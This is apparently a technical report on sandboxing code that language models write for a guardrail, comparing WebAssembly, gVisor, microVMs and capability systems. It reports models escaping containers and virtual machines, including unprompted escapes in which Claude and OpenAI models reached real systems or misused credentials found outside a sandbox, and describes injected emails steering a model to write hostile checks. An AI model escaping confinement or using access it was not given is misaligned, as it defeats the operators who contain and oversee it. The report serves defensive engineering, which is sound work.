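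Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly. Developers often run it in web browsers, which put their own sandbox around each page, but also on servers inside Node.js or a similar program called Deno. A toolkit called Emscripten compiles the interpreter and generates JavaScript code that stands in for an operating system, including a file system that exists only in memory.

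In August 2026 two researchers at the security company Cyera reported escapes from seven products that ran Python this way (Tokarev and Pearl, 2026, *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*). All seven used a denylist to block some of Python's modules or functions, but none of the lists accounted for a standard Python module that calls functions written in C. Through that module, untrusted code could reach functions that Emscripten exports, some of which run text as JavaScript in the host.

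The memory isolation worked throughout. The code escaped through functions that the host had made available, and only a denylist, with the usual weaknesses of denylists, was meant to keep Python from reaching them. Four of the escapes received CVEs.

| Product | Flaw | Severity | Ran inside | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | CVE-2025-68668 | 9.9 | Node.js | Replaced Pyodide with ordinary Python in a separate runner |
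| Grist | CVE-2026-24002 | 9.1 | Node.js | Moved Pyodide to Deno with restricted permissions |
| Terrarium | CVE-2026-61522 | 9.3 | Node.js | Archived the project without fixing this flaw |
| smolagents | CVE-2026-10613 | 8.3 | Deno | Removed the WebAssembly option |

The other three products were langchain-sandbox, stlite and cibuildwheel. The maintainers of langchain-sandbox archived it, and those of stlite and cibuildwheel said that whoever deploys the software is responsible for isolation. Tokarev and Pearl consider that reasonable for a library if its documentation states the requirement clearly. cibuildwheel builds and tests Python packages, sometimes on machines that hold the keys for publishing them, so a hostile test could endanger a package's users as well as the machine.

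Several popular Python packages for networking and drawing charts depend on Pyodide's connection to JavaScript, according to a proposal to build a similar connection into Python itself. But a product that leaves this connection open to untrusted code has almost no sandbox. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) describes this mistake in mcp-run-python, a server that runs Python for AI agents. Untrusted code could replace the server's other tools with malicious versions while the server appeared to work normally.

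GitLab gave that flaw a severity score of only 5.8 and listed no fix in May 2026. The flaw would deserve a higher score in a guardrail, because a hostile check could replace the function that records verdicts and so corrupt every later verdict.

### What the host permits after an escape

Once untrusted code is running as JavaScript, the damage it can do depends on the host runtime. Node.js normally lets a program read files, start other programs and read environment variables with all the rights of the Node.js process. Deno blocks each of these unless the operator permits it.

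Deno's permissions helped only as far as developers kept them narrow. smolagents gave Deno permission to run other programs so that agents could use their tools, which meant an attacker who reached Deno could also run programs. Grist's new version lets code read Deno's environment variables, which is harmless only if those variables hold no secrets.

langchain-sandbox had a further problem. Tokarev and Pearl found a route to running commands that went through Emscripten's imitation of the operating system, and Deno's setting for starting programs didn't cover it. An operator who relies on Deno should therefore test what the permissions actually stop, and preferably put the whole process inside another barrier.

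Grist is a spreadsheet whose formulas are Python programs. According to the official record, CVE Program's *pyodide sandbox option is insecure* (2026), Pyodide on Node.js lacks a "useful sandbox barrier", and opening a malicious document could run programs on the server. Grist offered several sandboxes, and the flaw affected only operators who had chosen Pyodide. Version 1.7.9 moved Pyodide from Node.js to Deno. The record also suggests switching to Grist's gVisor sandbox, which doesn't depend on restrictions inside Python.

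### smolagents and the promise of no host access

Hugging Face added the WebAssembly executor to smolagents in version 1.20.0 and promised users isolated execution with "no host access". The manual for version 1.25.0 still described the isolation as strong and the default Deno permissions as the minimum needed, but those defaults included permission to start programs.

Tokarev and Pearl date the executor's removal to May 2026 in one place and to early 2026 in another. May is more likely, because *smolagents 1.25.0* (Roucher, 2026), released on 14 May, still lists the executor, while the Hugging Face manual for version 1.26.0 does not. The 1.26.0 manual also omits the 1.25.0 manual's claim that the ordinary local executor was suitable for untrusted code.

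The WebAssembly executor was always optional, so most smolagents users probably never ran it. Those who did presumably chose it to get more protection than the default provided.

### Terrarium's two flaws

Cohere, a language model developer, published Terrarium to run code written by users or models. Terrarium ran Pyodide in Node.js inside a container, and researchers found two separate ways to escape Pyodide.

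The first was CVE-2026-5752. Terrarium gave the Python code a stand-in for an object that browsers normally provide. CERT Coordination Center's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) explains that the stand-in was an ordinary JavaScript object, which kept its links to the host's functions. Untrusted code could follow those links and run commands as root inside the container. vm2 and smolagents' local executor had similar problems with reflection. Running the Python interpreter in WebAssembly didn't prevent the flaw, because Terrarium had passed a host object across the boundary. OSV's *CVE-2026-5752* (2026) rates it 9.3.

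Cohere fixed the first escape in version 1.0.1 and announced that there would be no more releases. In April 2026 the CERT Coordination Center told users that they could either upgrade to 1.0.1 or stop using Terrarium. Users who upgraded were still exposed to the second escape, which Tokarev and Pearl describe. It is just as severe and has since been assigned CVE-2026-61522.

The container remained as a second barrier, so neither flaw alone gave an attacker control of the whole machine. In some set-ups, though, that barrier was weak, because the attacker would have root access inside the container and might reach databases and other services on its network. In the set-up that Tokarev and Pearl tested, Terrarium also ran submitted code without requiring a login.

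### n8n after Pyodide

n8n automates office tasks by connecting services such as email and databases, and users can add steps written in Python. Because of CVE-2025-68668, anyone allowed to edit a workflow could run commands with n8n's own privileges and take the passwords and keys for the connected services. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68668* (2025) lists every version from 1.0.0 up to 2.0.0 as affected.

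n8n fixed the vulnerability by dropping WebAssembly. According to Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node*, version 1.111.0 introduced an optional runner for ordinary Python, and version 2.0.0 made it the default. The runner is a separate process, but it still relies on restrictions within the language to limit what Python code can do.

In January 2026 a new flaw, CVE-2026-0863, let users get around those restrictions with ordinary Python features. The flaw doesn't involve WebAssembly, but it shows that n8n's repair depended on how the operator had set up the runner. GCVE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026) explains that in internal mode, n8n starts the runner under its own user account, so an attacker could take over n8n completely. In external mode, the runner has its own container, and the attacker's code stays there. SC Media reports a severity score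 of 8.5.

More escapes from n8n's Python sandbox followed, including one in February (GitLab, *CVE-2026-25115*, 2026) and another in June (GitLab, *CVE-2026-49444*, 2026). A third (NVD, *CVE-2026-27494 Detail*) could again compromise the whole host in internal mode, and in external mode it might give an attacker access to other tasks on the same runner. A guardrail that ran all its checks in one long-lived container would have the same weakness, since a hostile check could interfere with later ones.

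n8n's *Set up task runners* now calls internal mode "insecure by design" and says that a future version will remove it. For now, an operator who doesn't choose a mode still gets the internal one. Upgrading fixed the Pyodide flaw, but it didn't by itself put a strong barrier around the Python code.

### Flaws in the runtime

WebAssembly's guarantees hold only if the runtime enforces them correctly. On 9 April 2026, Wasmtime's developers released fixes for 12 flaws, three times as many as in all of 2025. The Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that the team found 11 of them in a three-week search with language models. Two of the flaws were critical and could let a module reach memory outside its sandbox.

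A default installation of Wasmtime was safe from both vulnerabilities. CVE-2026-34971 affected only machines with 64-bit Arm processors. The Julia programming language's advisory, *Wasmtime*, says it was harmless if the operator had left on the defences against Spectre, a type of attack that infers secrets from traces a processor leaves when it runs instructions ahead of time. CVE-2026-34987 was in a compiler called Winch, which Wasmtime doesn't use by default, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Wasmtime*.

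Some of the lesser flaws also matter for a guardrail. CVE-2026-34941, a mistake in converting text that one module passed to another, could crash the host process in the default configuration. The hospital's check would be exposed to this flaw only if it exchanged text with another module, and running Wasmtime in a separate process would protect the guardrail from such crashes. CVE-2026-34988 could leak data between modules that used the same pool of memory, which would be a concern if successive checks handled different patients' records.

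Wasmtime's extra precautions seem to help. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-24116*, another compiler mistake could make a module read slightly past its memory. The unused addresses around that memory normally caught the read, and even without them the data wouldn't reach the module unless the compiler had a second bug.

Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a program, could in principle rule out some of these mistakes. Researchers had verified the rules that Cranelift, Wasmtime's main compiler, uses to turn a module's operations into machine instructions. CVE-2026-34971 was a mistake in those rules, but it was introduced in version 32.0.0, and nobody had updated the mathematical model to match. When the team updated it, the verification found the same bug that the language models had found.

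The Bytecode Alliance plans to run the verification on every change to the rules, which would have caught this flaw before release. But it wouldn't cover the four of the 11 flaws that were in Winch, which has its own code for producing machine instructions, or the three in text handling. A claim that a WebAssembly sandbox has been verified therefore means little unless we know which part and version the proof covers.

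### The hospital's check with no imports

The hospital's check needs no imports. The guardrail can copy the two lists into the module's memory, call the function that compares them, and read back the label. Without imports, the module also has no clock, which makes Spectre attacks a little harder because they usually depend on measuring very short times.

A WebAssembly module has to declare its imports, so the guardrail can reject any check that has them, without anyone reading its code. A check without imports can still run forever or fill its memory, so the guardrail also has to limit its running time and memory use.

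This is simple if the check compiles directly to WebAssembly. A model could write the check in Rust, but the operator would then have to compile it, which takes time and exposes the compiler to untrusted code. GuardAgent's model writes Python, so the operator would more likely put a Python interpreter in the module and pass the check to it as text.

The import list then belongs to the interpreter and is the same for every check. An operator can review it once, but it may be much longer than a check that compares two lists needs. With Pyodide, the review also has to cover Emscripten's JavaScript and the permissions of Node.js or Deno. Tokarev and Pearl recommend removing the dangerous exported functions from the compiled file. This is more reliable than hiding them in Python, because code can't call removed functions.

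Willison looked at a smaller alternative, running MicroPython, a compact version of Python, in a runtime such as Wasmtime. This avoids the JavaScript host. If the operator also supplies no powerful imports, a hostile check can use all of Python's reflection and still find nothing that opens a file. The check could still tamper with the interpreter, because WebAssembly doesn't separate them when they share a module. The guardrail should therefore run each check in a fresh copy of the interpreter.

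Both functions in GuardAgent's toolbox belong inside the module, even though people rather than a model wrote them. The published rule-comparing function runs text as code. If an operator kept it in the guardrail and supplied it to the module as an import, a check could use it to run code in the guardrail's own process, which would recreate the Pyodide flaw. Inside the module, running text as code gives a check no new powers.

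## How well do gVisor and virtual machines hold, now that models can find escapes?

An operator who wants to keep ordinary Python, without WebAssembly's import lists, can use a container, gVisor or a virtual machine, all of which put the barrier between the program and the host's operating system. As in PyPy's sandbox, reflection then helps an attacker much less. The remaining danger is a flaw in the barrier or a mistake in setting it up, and language models have become good at finding both.

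### Containers share the host's kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the whole machine. When a program needs something outside its own memory, such as a file or a network connection, it asks the kernel through a system call. A container is a group of processes that the kernel allows to see only part of the machine, usually with their own files, process list and network. *A field guide to sandboxes for AI* (Willison, 2026) explains that containers share the host's kernel, while gVisor and small virtual machines put another kernel in front of it.

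A hostile program in a container can therefore try to exploit any flaw in the host's kernel that its system calls reach, and one successful exploit may give it control of the whole machine. An operator can also undo the isolation by accident, for example by giving a container access to Docker's control interface, which lets it start a new container with full access to the host's files.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises against relying on containers alone. It recommends a virtual machine as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges, according to Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. EVOLVE's checks run in ordinary Docker containers, which Marchand and colleagues say much open-source software for agents still uses.

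### gVisor answers system calls itself

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary process and answers the program's system calls itself. If a check asks which processes are running, the Sentry answers from its own records and the request never reaches the host's kernel.

Some files exist on the host, so a separate process, the Gofer, controls which of them the Sentry can use. The Sentry also needs a few services from the host's kernel, such as memory, so a filter restricts it to an allowlist of system calls. An attacker who takes over the Sentry controls a process with few rights and needs another flaw to reach the host.

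These filters can have gaps. In gVisor's first year, the allowlist mistakenly permitted a system call for renaming files, which let code in the sandbox rename files on the host (CVE-2018-16359). Google's developers fixed this in August 2018.

The extra kernel makes system calls slower. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young et al., 2019) found that simple system calls took 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container, and opening a file took 216 times as long. gVisor's developers have since reworked how it handles files, so the second figure is probably out of date. Neither delay would affect the hospital's check much, because it compares two lists and opens almost no files beyond those Python needs to start.

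gVisor also has to imitate Linux closely enough for ordinary programs to work. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, describe the largest published test of this. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents that write and test software. Its engineers ran 74,379 programming cases both in gVisor and in ordinary containers. The ordinary containers gave the correct result in 86.78% of cases. gVisor managed 85.18% at first and 86.91% after repairs.

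gVisor didn't cause most of the failures, since about 13% of cases also failed in ordinary containers. Some failures came from tests that depended on timing. In an Android project, one part of the build sometimes tried to write to a directory while another tried to delete it. gVisor's slower system calls made this clash more frequent, but the same test had failed in five of seven runs without gVisor. A guardrail's checks should fail this way less often because they don't build software or run several jobs at once.

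Tan and colleagues work for Tencent and published their account on gVisor's own website. Their comparison is still good evidence that gVisor can run a wide range of real programs. But it provides little evidence about security, because the programs were ordinary software tests and none attempted to escape.

Anthropic also uses gVisor for code that runs in Claude.ai, according to *How we contain Claude across products* (Willison, 2026). Use by large companies is mildly reassuring, since they have a lot to lose and many people try to attack their services. But an operator who uses the same sandbox without the companies' other precautions gets only part of the protection.

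### MicroVMs have their own kernel

A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel, called the guest kernel. The processor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's, and a program called a hypervisor manages the guest and provides virtual devices such as disks and network cards. A hostile check that takes over the guest kernel is still inside the virtual machine. To escape, it has to exploit a flaw in the virtual devices, the host's virtualization code or the processor.

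Those devices account for much of the attack surface. QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, can imitate many kinds of hardware, including old equipment that few people need. A microVM has only a few devices, starts quickly and runs one workload. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, gives each microVM little beyond a disk, a network card, a console and a channel to the host. A companion program called the jailer restricts the Firecracker process in case an attacker takes it over.

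Even a small set of devices can contain a serious flaw. CVE-2019-18960 was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in Firecracker's channel to the host. It affected versions 0.18.0 and 0.19.0 and could cause crashes that an attacker might be able to exploit. Amazon's developers fixed it in the next releases.

Firecracker's developers reported in 2020 that a microVM could start running an application within about 125 milliseconds and needed less than five megabytes of memory beyond the guest's own. CodeRabbit needs 0.7 seconds to start a sandbox, which is much slower, but the 125 milliseconds don't include loading Python. A guardrail can avoid most of the delay by keeping a few machines ready, and it can discard each one after a single check.

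Tan and colleagues chose gVisor over microVMs mainly because of cost. They write that microVMs have to run directly on physical machines, while gVisor also works inside the virtual machines that cloud companies rent. They also expected gVisor to start faster and use fewer resources, but they don't publish measurements. For a hospital that already rents virtual machines, gVisor would probably be easier.

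### SandboxEscapeBench tests known weaknesses

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a researcher at the University of Oxford published SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to measure whether models can break out of containers. The model uses a command line in a container that runs inside a virtual machine. It succeeds if it reads a file in the virtual machine but outside the container, so a model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine.

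The benchmark has 18 tasks in three groups. Four involve Kubernetes, a system for managing many containers. Eight involve the software that runs containers or the privileges an operator gives them, and six involve the kernel or how the container is separated from it. Marchand and colleagues deliberately left one known weakness in each task. They told the model to escape but not what the weakness was, and usually gave it full administrative rights inside the container.

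The models made five attempts at each task, or 90 in all. The first group could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Marchand and colleagues then tested newer models with a limit of 100 million. The table gives overall success rates for some of the models; the rates for the newer models come from the published counts of failures.

| Model | Budget per attempt (million tokens) | Successful attempts (%) |
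|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 64 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 | 18 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 | 16 |

Marchand and colleagues also give 56% for Opus 4.5, probably because they left out attempts that ended early with errors. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both escaped every time on the six easiest tasks, which they estimate would each take a security professional less than half an hour, but neither model solved any of the five hardest. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once.

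The larger budget probably explains part of that improvement, because success in the original tests rose steadily as models used more tokens. Marchand and colleagues also tested telling models which weakness a task contained. This roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks but helped GPT-5 little.

Attempts were cheap. Many cost about one dollar, so an attacker could afford to repeat them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

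1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of escaping, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one escape. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model that misses a flaw once may keep missing it. Still, a low success rate per attempt gives little assurance if an attacker can try again.

These rates don't measure how likely an escape is from a well-maintained container. Eight of the 18 weaknesses are settings an operator can avoid, such as unnecessary privileges. The other ten are flaws with CVEs from 2016 to 2024, so an up-to-date machine shouldn't have them. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that every successful escape in its early tests used a weakness that was already public. AISI also keeps a private set of tests.

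However, the benchmark's development suggests that such mistakes are easy to make. Its designers were security specialists trying to leave only one way out of each container, yet models found four unintended escape routes. Two used default login details for the virtual machine, and two used kernel flaws other than the one under test.

Some newer models also crashed the sandbox while trying to escape, in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and 20 of Opus 4.6's 31. The benchmark counts a crash as a failure because it would stop the attacker and probably alert the operator. In a guardrail, a crash could still delay every action waiting for a verdict, particularly if many checks share one virtual machine.

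SandboxEscapeBench doesn't test gVisor, and its rules exclude escapes from the outer virtual machine. Its results are a good reason not to rely on an ordinary container, but they don't show how well these two stronger options prevent escapes.

### Three escapes from a QEMU virtual machine

A test in August 2026, described in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026), did cover virtual machines. Dinaburg, who works at the security company Trail of Bits, asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from a virtual machine and read a file on the host. The virtual machine ran on a personal development computer with QEMU and KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that supports virtual machines.

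After about an hour, an attack by the model froze the computer without completing the escape. The model had found that the host's kernel had a flaw made public a few weeks earlier, and had built its own attack on it. Dinaburg still counts this as the first of three escapes because the model would probably have succeeded with more work.

Dinaburg then updated the kernel, and the model escaped through libslirp, a library that gives virtual machines network access. The model combined a known flaw that was still unpatched in Dinaburg's version of Linux with a bug that the library's developers had fixed without giving it a CVE. An operator who watches only for CVEs would have missed the second bug.

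For the last attempt, Dinaburg built the newest versions of QEMU and libslirp and left out features that the machine didn't need. The model worked for about 12 hours, abandoned several failed approaches, and escaped with a chain of four flaws, three of them previously unknown. The kernel's developers had already fixed the fourth, but the fix hadn't reached Dinaburg's system because nobody had recognised the flaw as a security problem.

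The set-up favoured the model in some ways. The model started outside the virtual machine and connected to it, so that it could keep working when the virtual machine crashed. It may therefore have learned things about the host that an agent inside would have had to work out. The computer ran an older release of Debian Linux, and Dinaburg had switched off the kernel's defences against some processor flaws. Switching them off probably made little difference, because the model tried to exploit those flaws and found them too unreliable.

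The test also involved only one computer and one model, which was unusually skilled in security. Even so, the final escape is strong evidence that an up-to-date virtual machine monitor may not stop a capable agent with hours to work. Dinaburg concludes that operators can no longer assume an ordinary virtual machine will contain such an agent.

The second escape used flaws in libslirp, and the third used a flaw in QEMU. Firecracker contains neither, so those two attacks wouldn't work against it unchanged. But Firecracker also relies on KVM, so a flaw in that part of the host's kernel could affect it.

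### Ability and inclination

Marchand et al. and Dinaburg both told the models to escape. They were measuring ability, and a model that can escape may not try when it has some other job. Even SandboxEscapeBench results depend to some extent on willingness as well as ability. GPT-5.2 stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures, and almost half its attempts contained language that resembled a refusal, so its low score may partly reflect reluctance.

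Models sometimes leave a sandbox without being told to. Anthropic says its Claude models have "helpfully" escaped to finish a task. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 use a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, an incident Anthropic rated low-severity.

Other cases have been more serious. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes a review that followed, which found three cases where a Claude model reached the internet during a security test and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems.

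Anthropic now measures models' inclination to escape with a test called Siren. The test gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful outside, such as a password or file, without telling the model that it may leave (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). The 26 weakened environments include gVisor containers and virtual machines, all inside a stronger outer sandbox, according to a Chinese news report (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*).

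*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest Claude models reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of more than 1,700 scenarios. In 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed, compared with 25.8% for the older Mythos 5.

Faisal also reports a separate Anthropic test that used deliberately weakened sandboxes in more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%.

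The newer model's tendency to misuse a weak sandbox has fallen, while its ability to find flaws has risen. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in another Anthropic test, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5.

In Siren, models were 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox when the prompt named its type and listed six rules about its limits. Giving them a tool for reporting weaknesses also helped. With these instructions, the reporting tool and a system that checked commands before they ran, five of the six models never misused outside material, and Mythos 5 did so in 0.1% of scenarios.

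All these percentages come from scenarios that Anthropic designed to be tempting, so they aren't estimates of how often models escape in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would otherwise. Anthropic says that prompts don't replace configuring the sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

A model's inclination to escape matters most in test-based grading, where the model under test writes the code and may benefit from finding the answers. It matters less for a guardrail like GuardAgent, where the main worry is that an outsider's email misleads the model into writing hostile code that serves the outsider's aims. A low rate of unprompted escapes doesn't show how often a model would follow such an email, and a rule in the prompt can't restrain code once it is running.

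### What carries over to a short check

The hospital's check needs two short lists and perhaps one second to compare them, whereas an agent that writes software may need the internet, a command line and hours of work. The check's operator can therefore remove much of what helped the models escape.

The network is the most useful thing to remove. A virtual machine without a network connection doesn't need libslirp, which Dinaburg's model used in its second escape. The login details that models exploited while AISI was developing its benchmark would also have been useless without a connection. The check still needs a way to receive its lists and return its label, but one narrow channel is easier to examine than a full network.

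Credentials should also stay outside the sandbox. Willison quotes Anthropic's point that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox that never held them, whatever kind of failure occurs. The hospital's check needs no credentials, so keeping them out takes almost no work.

The time limit also helps. The models in these tests ran a command, studied the result and tried something else, sometimes for hours, while a generated check runs once and stops. GuardAgent's debugging step allows up to three rewrites, but Dinaburg gave GPT-5.6-Cyber far more freedom than that. A check that has two seconds and no model inside the sandbox has little chance of discovering a new flaw by itself.

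A time limit doesn't stop an attack prepared elsewhere, because a finished program may need only a moment to run. The attacker would still have to get the guardrail's model to write that program into a check. A limit on the length of checks would make this harder, and the hospital's check is only a few lines long. The operator should also limit repeated attempts. Crashes were common when models tried and failed to escape, so the operator should treat a crash as a denial and have someone investigate it.

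The operator can run gVisor inside an ordinary virtual machine. With this setup, an attacker would have to escape gVisor before trying to escape the virtual machine. Running both adds some delay and maintenance, and the operator has to update both layers promptly, even when an update isn't labelled as a security fix.

Given Dinaburg's results, it would also be sensible to run the checks on a dedicated physical machine, separate from the guardrail. An attacker who escaped both layers would then find no patient database or guardrail credentials there. They might still be able to change the results of other checks on that machine, so a hospital with several agents would have to decide which agents' checks can safely share a machine.

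## Can capability systems and restricted languages limit what a check can do?

Yes, and the limits can be very tight for a check as small as the hospital's. gVisor and virtual machines confine a program that may attempt any operation. A capability system lets the program use only the resources it has been given, and a policy language prevents the model from writing a general program. Neither ensures that the verdict is correct, and both depend on an interpreter or compiler that may have bugs.

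### References instead of names

Most operating systems protect files with access lists. Each file has a list of the accounts that may read or change it. When a program tries to open a file by name, the system checks the list for the account the program runs under. Every program therefore has all the rights of its account, including rights its task doesn't need.

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants permission to use it, so only code that holds the reference can use the resource. *LACUNA* (2026), which describes a way to let models fill gaps in a program, traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn and to Miller's 2006 thesis, *Robust Composition*. Dennis and Van Horn gave each running computation its own list of capabilities, which the system kept and the computation couldn't forge. Miller applied the same idea to objects inside a programming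 language. In that model, code can get a reference to an object only by starting with it, creating the object, or receiving the reference from code that already has it.

Suppose a table has a row for each program and a column for each resource, and each cell records what that program may do with that resource. An access list stores one column with the resource, and a capability list stores one row with the program. Both can record the same permissions, but requests work differently in each. If Hardy's compiler had required a reference to the output file instead of its name, the user could not have passed the billing file to it, because the user had no reference to that file.

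Someone who holds a capability can also pass on a weaker version of it, which is called attenuation. If *c* is the original reference and *c*′ the one handed over, then

rights(*c*′) ⊆ rights(*c*).

For example, the hospital's guardrail may be able to read and change the whole table of roles. It could give a check either a function that returns only the administrator's list or a copy of that list. The check can't use the copy to reach the table.

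Capsicum brings this approach to the FreeBSD operating system. A program opens the files it needs and then enters a mode in which it can't open others by name. It can give up rights to an open file, such as write access, but it can't add any. Hardened JavaScript takes a similar approach within a language. It freezes the built-in objects that all code shares and runs untrusted code in compartments, where the host chooses which functions are available. A compartment still shares the host's process, so an endless loop inside one can stall the host.

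### Monty, a Python interpreter with little to reach

Pydantic's *Monty* describes an interpreter for a subset of Python, built to run code that models write. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, code in Monty can't read a file, open a connection or start a program unless the operator grants that ability, because the interpreter has no operation for doing so. By default the code can read the clock and get random numbers, but the operator can set both in advance.

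An operator grants access by supplying host functions or objects. Monty limits what code can do with these objects through allowlists that start empty. In Pydantic's example, the code can see a bank account's owner and balance and withdraw money, but can't close the account.

Monty is also fast. Pydantic reports that it takes 0.8 milliseconds to get a new Monty sandbox and add two numbers, compared with 195 for a local Docker container and 2,700 for Pyodide in Deno. The comparison favours Monty because it drew on a pool of workers that were already running, while the others started from nothing. Even so, Monty is probably fast enough for a guardrail to use on every action an agent takes.

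The drawback is that checks must be written in a smaller language. Willison (2026) found in *pydantic-monty investigation* that Monty leaves out large parts of Python and that unsupported features generally fail with a clear error. The hospital's check wouldn't need the missing features. A more complex check might fail, and the guardrail would then have to ask for a rewrite or deny the action.

Pydantic tested Monty by inviting people to break out of it and read a secret. It received almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 internet addresses, and Owen Kwan of Veria Labs got the secret in less than 48 hours. The escape combined two bugs. Monty's garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer needs, could free a list while the program was still sorting it. Monty is written in Rust, a language that normally limits the damage from such a mistake to a crash, but Pydantic's developers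 had bypassed some of Rust's protections in a few places. An attacker could therefore put other data where the list had been and take control of the interpreter.

Version 0.0.16 fixed the flaw. Pydantic also audited the other places where Monty bypasses Rust's protections, but acknowledged that the collector, as designed, could still miss objects in use.

The code reached the secret by corrupting the program that enforced Monty's capability rules, much as hostile JavaScript did in Microsoft's malware scanner. The rules themselves didn't fail, since nobody had granted the code a way to read the secret. At that time Monty ran inside the host's process.

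Pydantic has since moved the interpreter into separate worker processes. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports that nobody escaped in the second round, which began in late May 2026, and announces a third round for August with a bounty of up to $20,000. Pydantic (2026) released version 1.7.0 on 24 November and labels it stable.

The workers start with no environment variables, so they hold none of the host's keys. But Monty doesn't put them in a container or filter their system calls, so an attacker who took over a worker would presumably have the file and network rights of its account. Monty reuses each worker for up to 1,000 sessions by default, but Pydantic recommends one session per worker when callers don't trust each other. A hospital should use one session per worker and run the workers inside gVisor or a virtual machine.

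### Checking capabilities before the code runs

Monty enforces its limits while the code runs. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, use a compiler to reject unsafe code beforehand. Their system, TACIT, has agents write in Scala, and Scala's compiler can record in a function's type which capabilities the function may use. A function that turns a text into a number and uses no capabilities has the type

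String -> Int.

If the function also wrote to a file *f*, the compiler would add *f* to the arrow and reject the function wherever the program required a pure function (one that uses no capabilities). TACIT also forbids reflection and other features that could hide a capability from the compiler.

A hospital could require each generated check to be a pure function from two lists to a label. The compiler would then reject any check that accessed a file or the network, without anyone reading the code. *LACUNA* makes the general point that the model's code can't use a capability that isn't available where the code is inserted.

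TACIT uses pure functions mainly to protect secrets. It puts confidential text in a container that lets pure functions process the contents but returns the result in another container. Odersky and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, with 131 trials per model. Most trials used hidden instructions, and in some the user asked for secrets directly. With the container, no secret reached either model's output. Without it, Sonnet leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11.

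Writing Scala barely hurt the agents' performance. On simulated customer service, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On software repair, MiniMax M2.5 scored slightly lower with TACIT, at 41.7% compared with 43.3%. The compiler returned at most 7.93% of the customer-service programs for another attempt.

These guarantees depend on the compiler, TACIT's library and the system that runs the compiled code. The compiler feature that tracks capabilities is still experimental. TACIT also can't control an external program once the agent has permission to start it, so Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical.

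### CaMeL keeps outside text away from the planner

A model that has read a hostile email can still write a misleading check in Monty or TACIT. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tackles this earlier step by controlling what the code-writing model reads. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

- A privileged model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a Python program that will carry out the request.
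- CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program. It stores what the tools return in variables, which the privileged model never sees.
- When the program needs to interpret outside text, such as an email, it calls a quarantined model that has no tools and can only return a value.
- The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these tags against the operator's policies before each tool call.

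When the program computes a value *z* from *x* and *y*, the tags combine:

sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

A summary that combines a public web page with a patient's record therefore counts as partly from the web, and only people allowed to read the record may receive it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they restrict data, whereas capabilities as Dennis and Van Horn defined them grant access to resources.

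Outside text can still affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step. A guardrail could use the same separation to prevent an email in the log from rewriting the check. VeriGuard gets the same protection by writing its checks in advance.

#### What the protection costs

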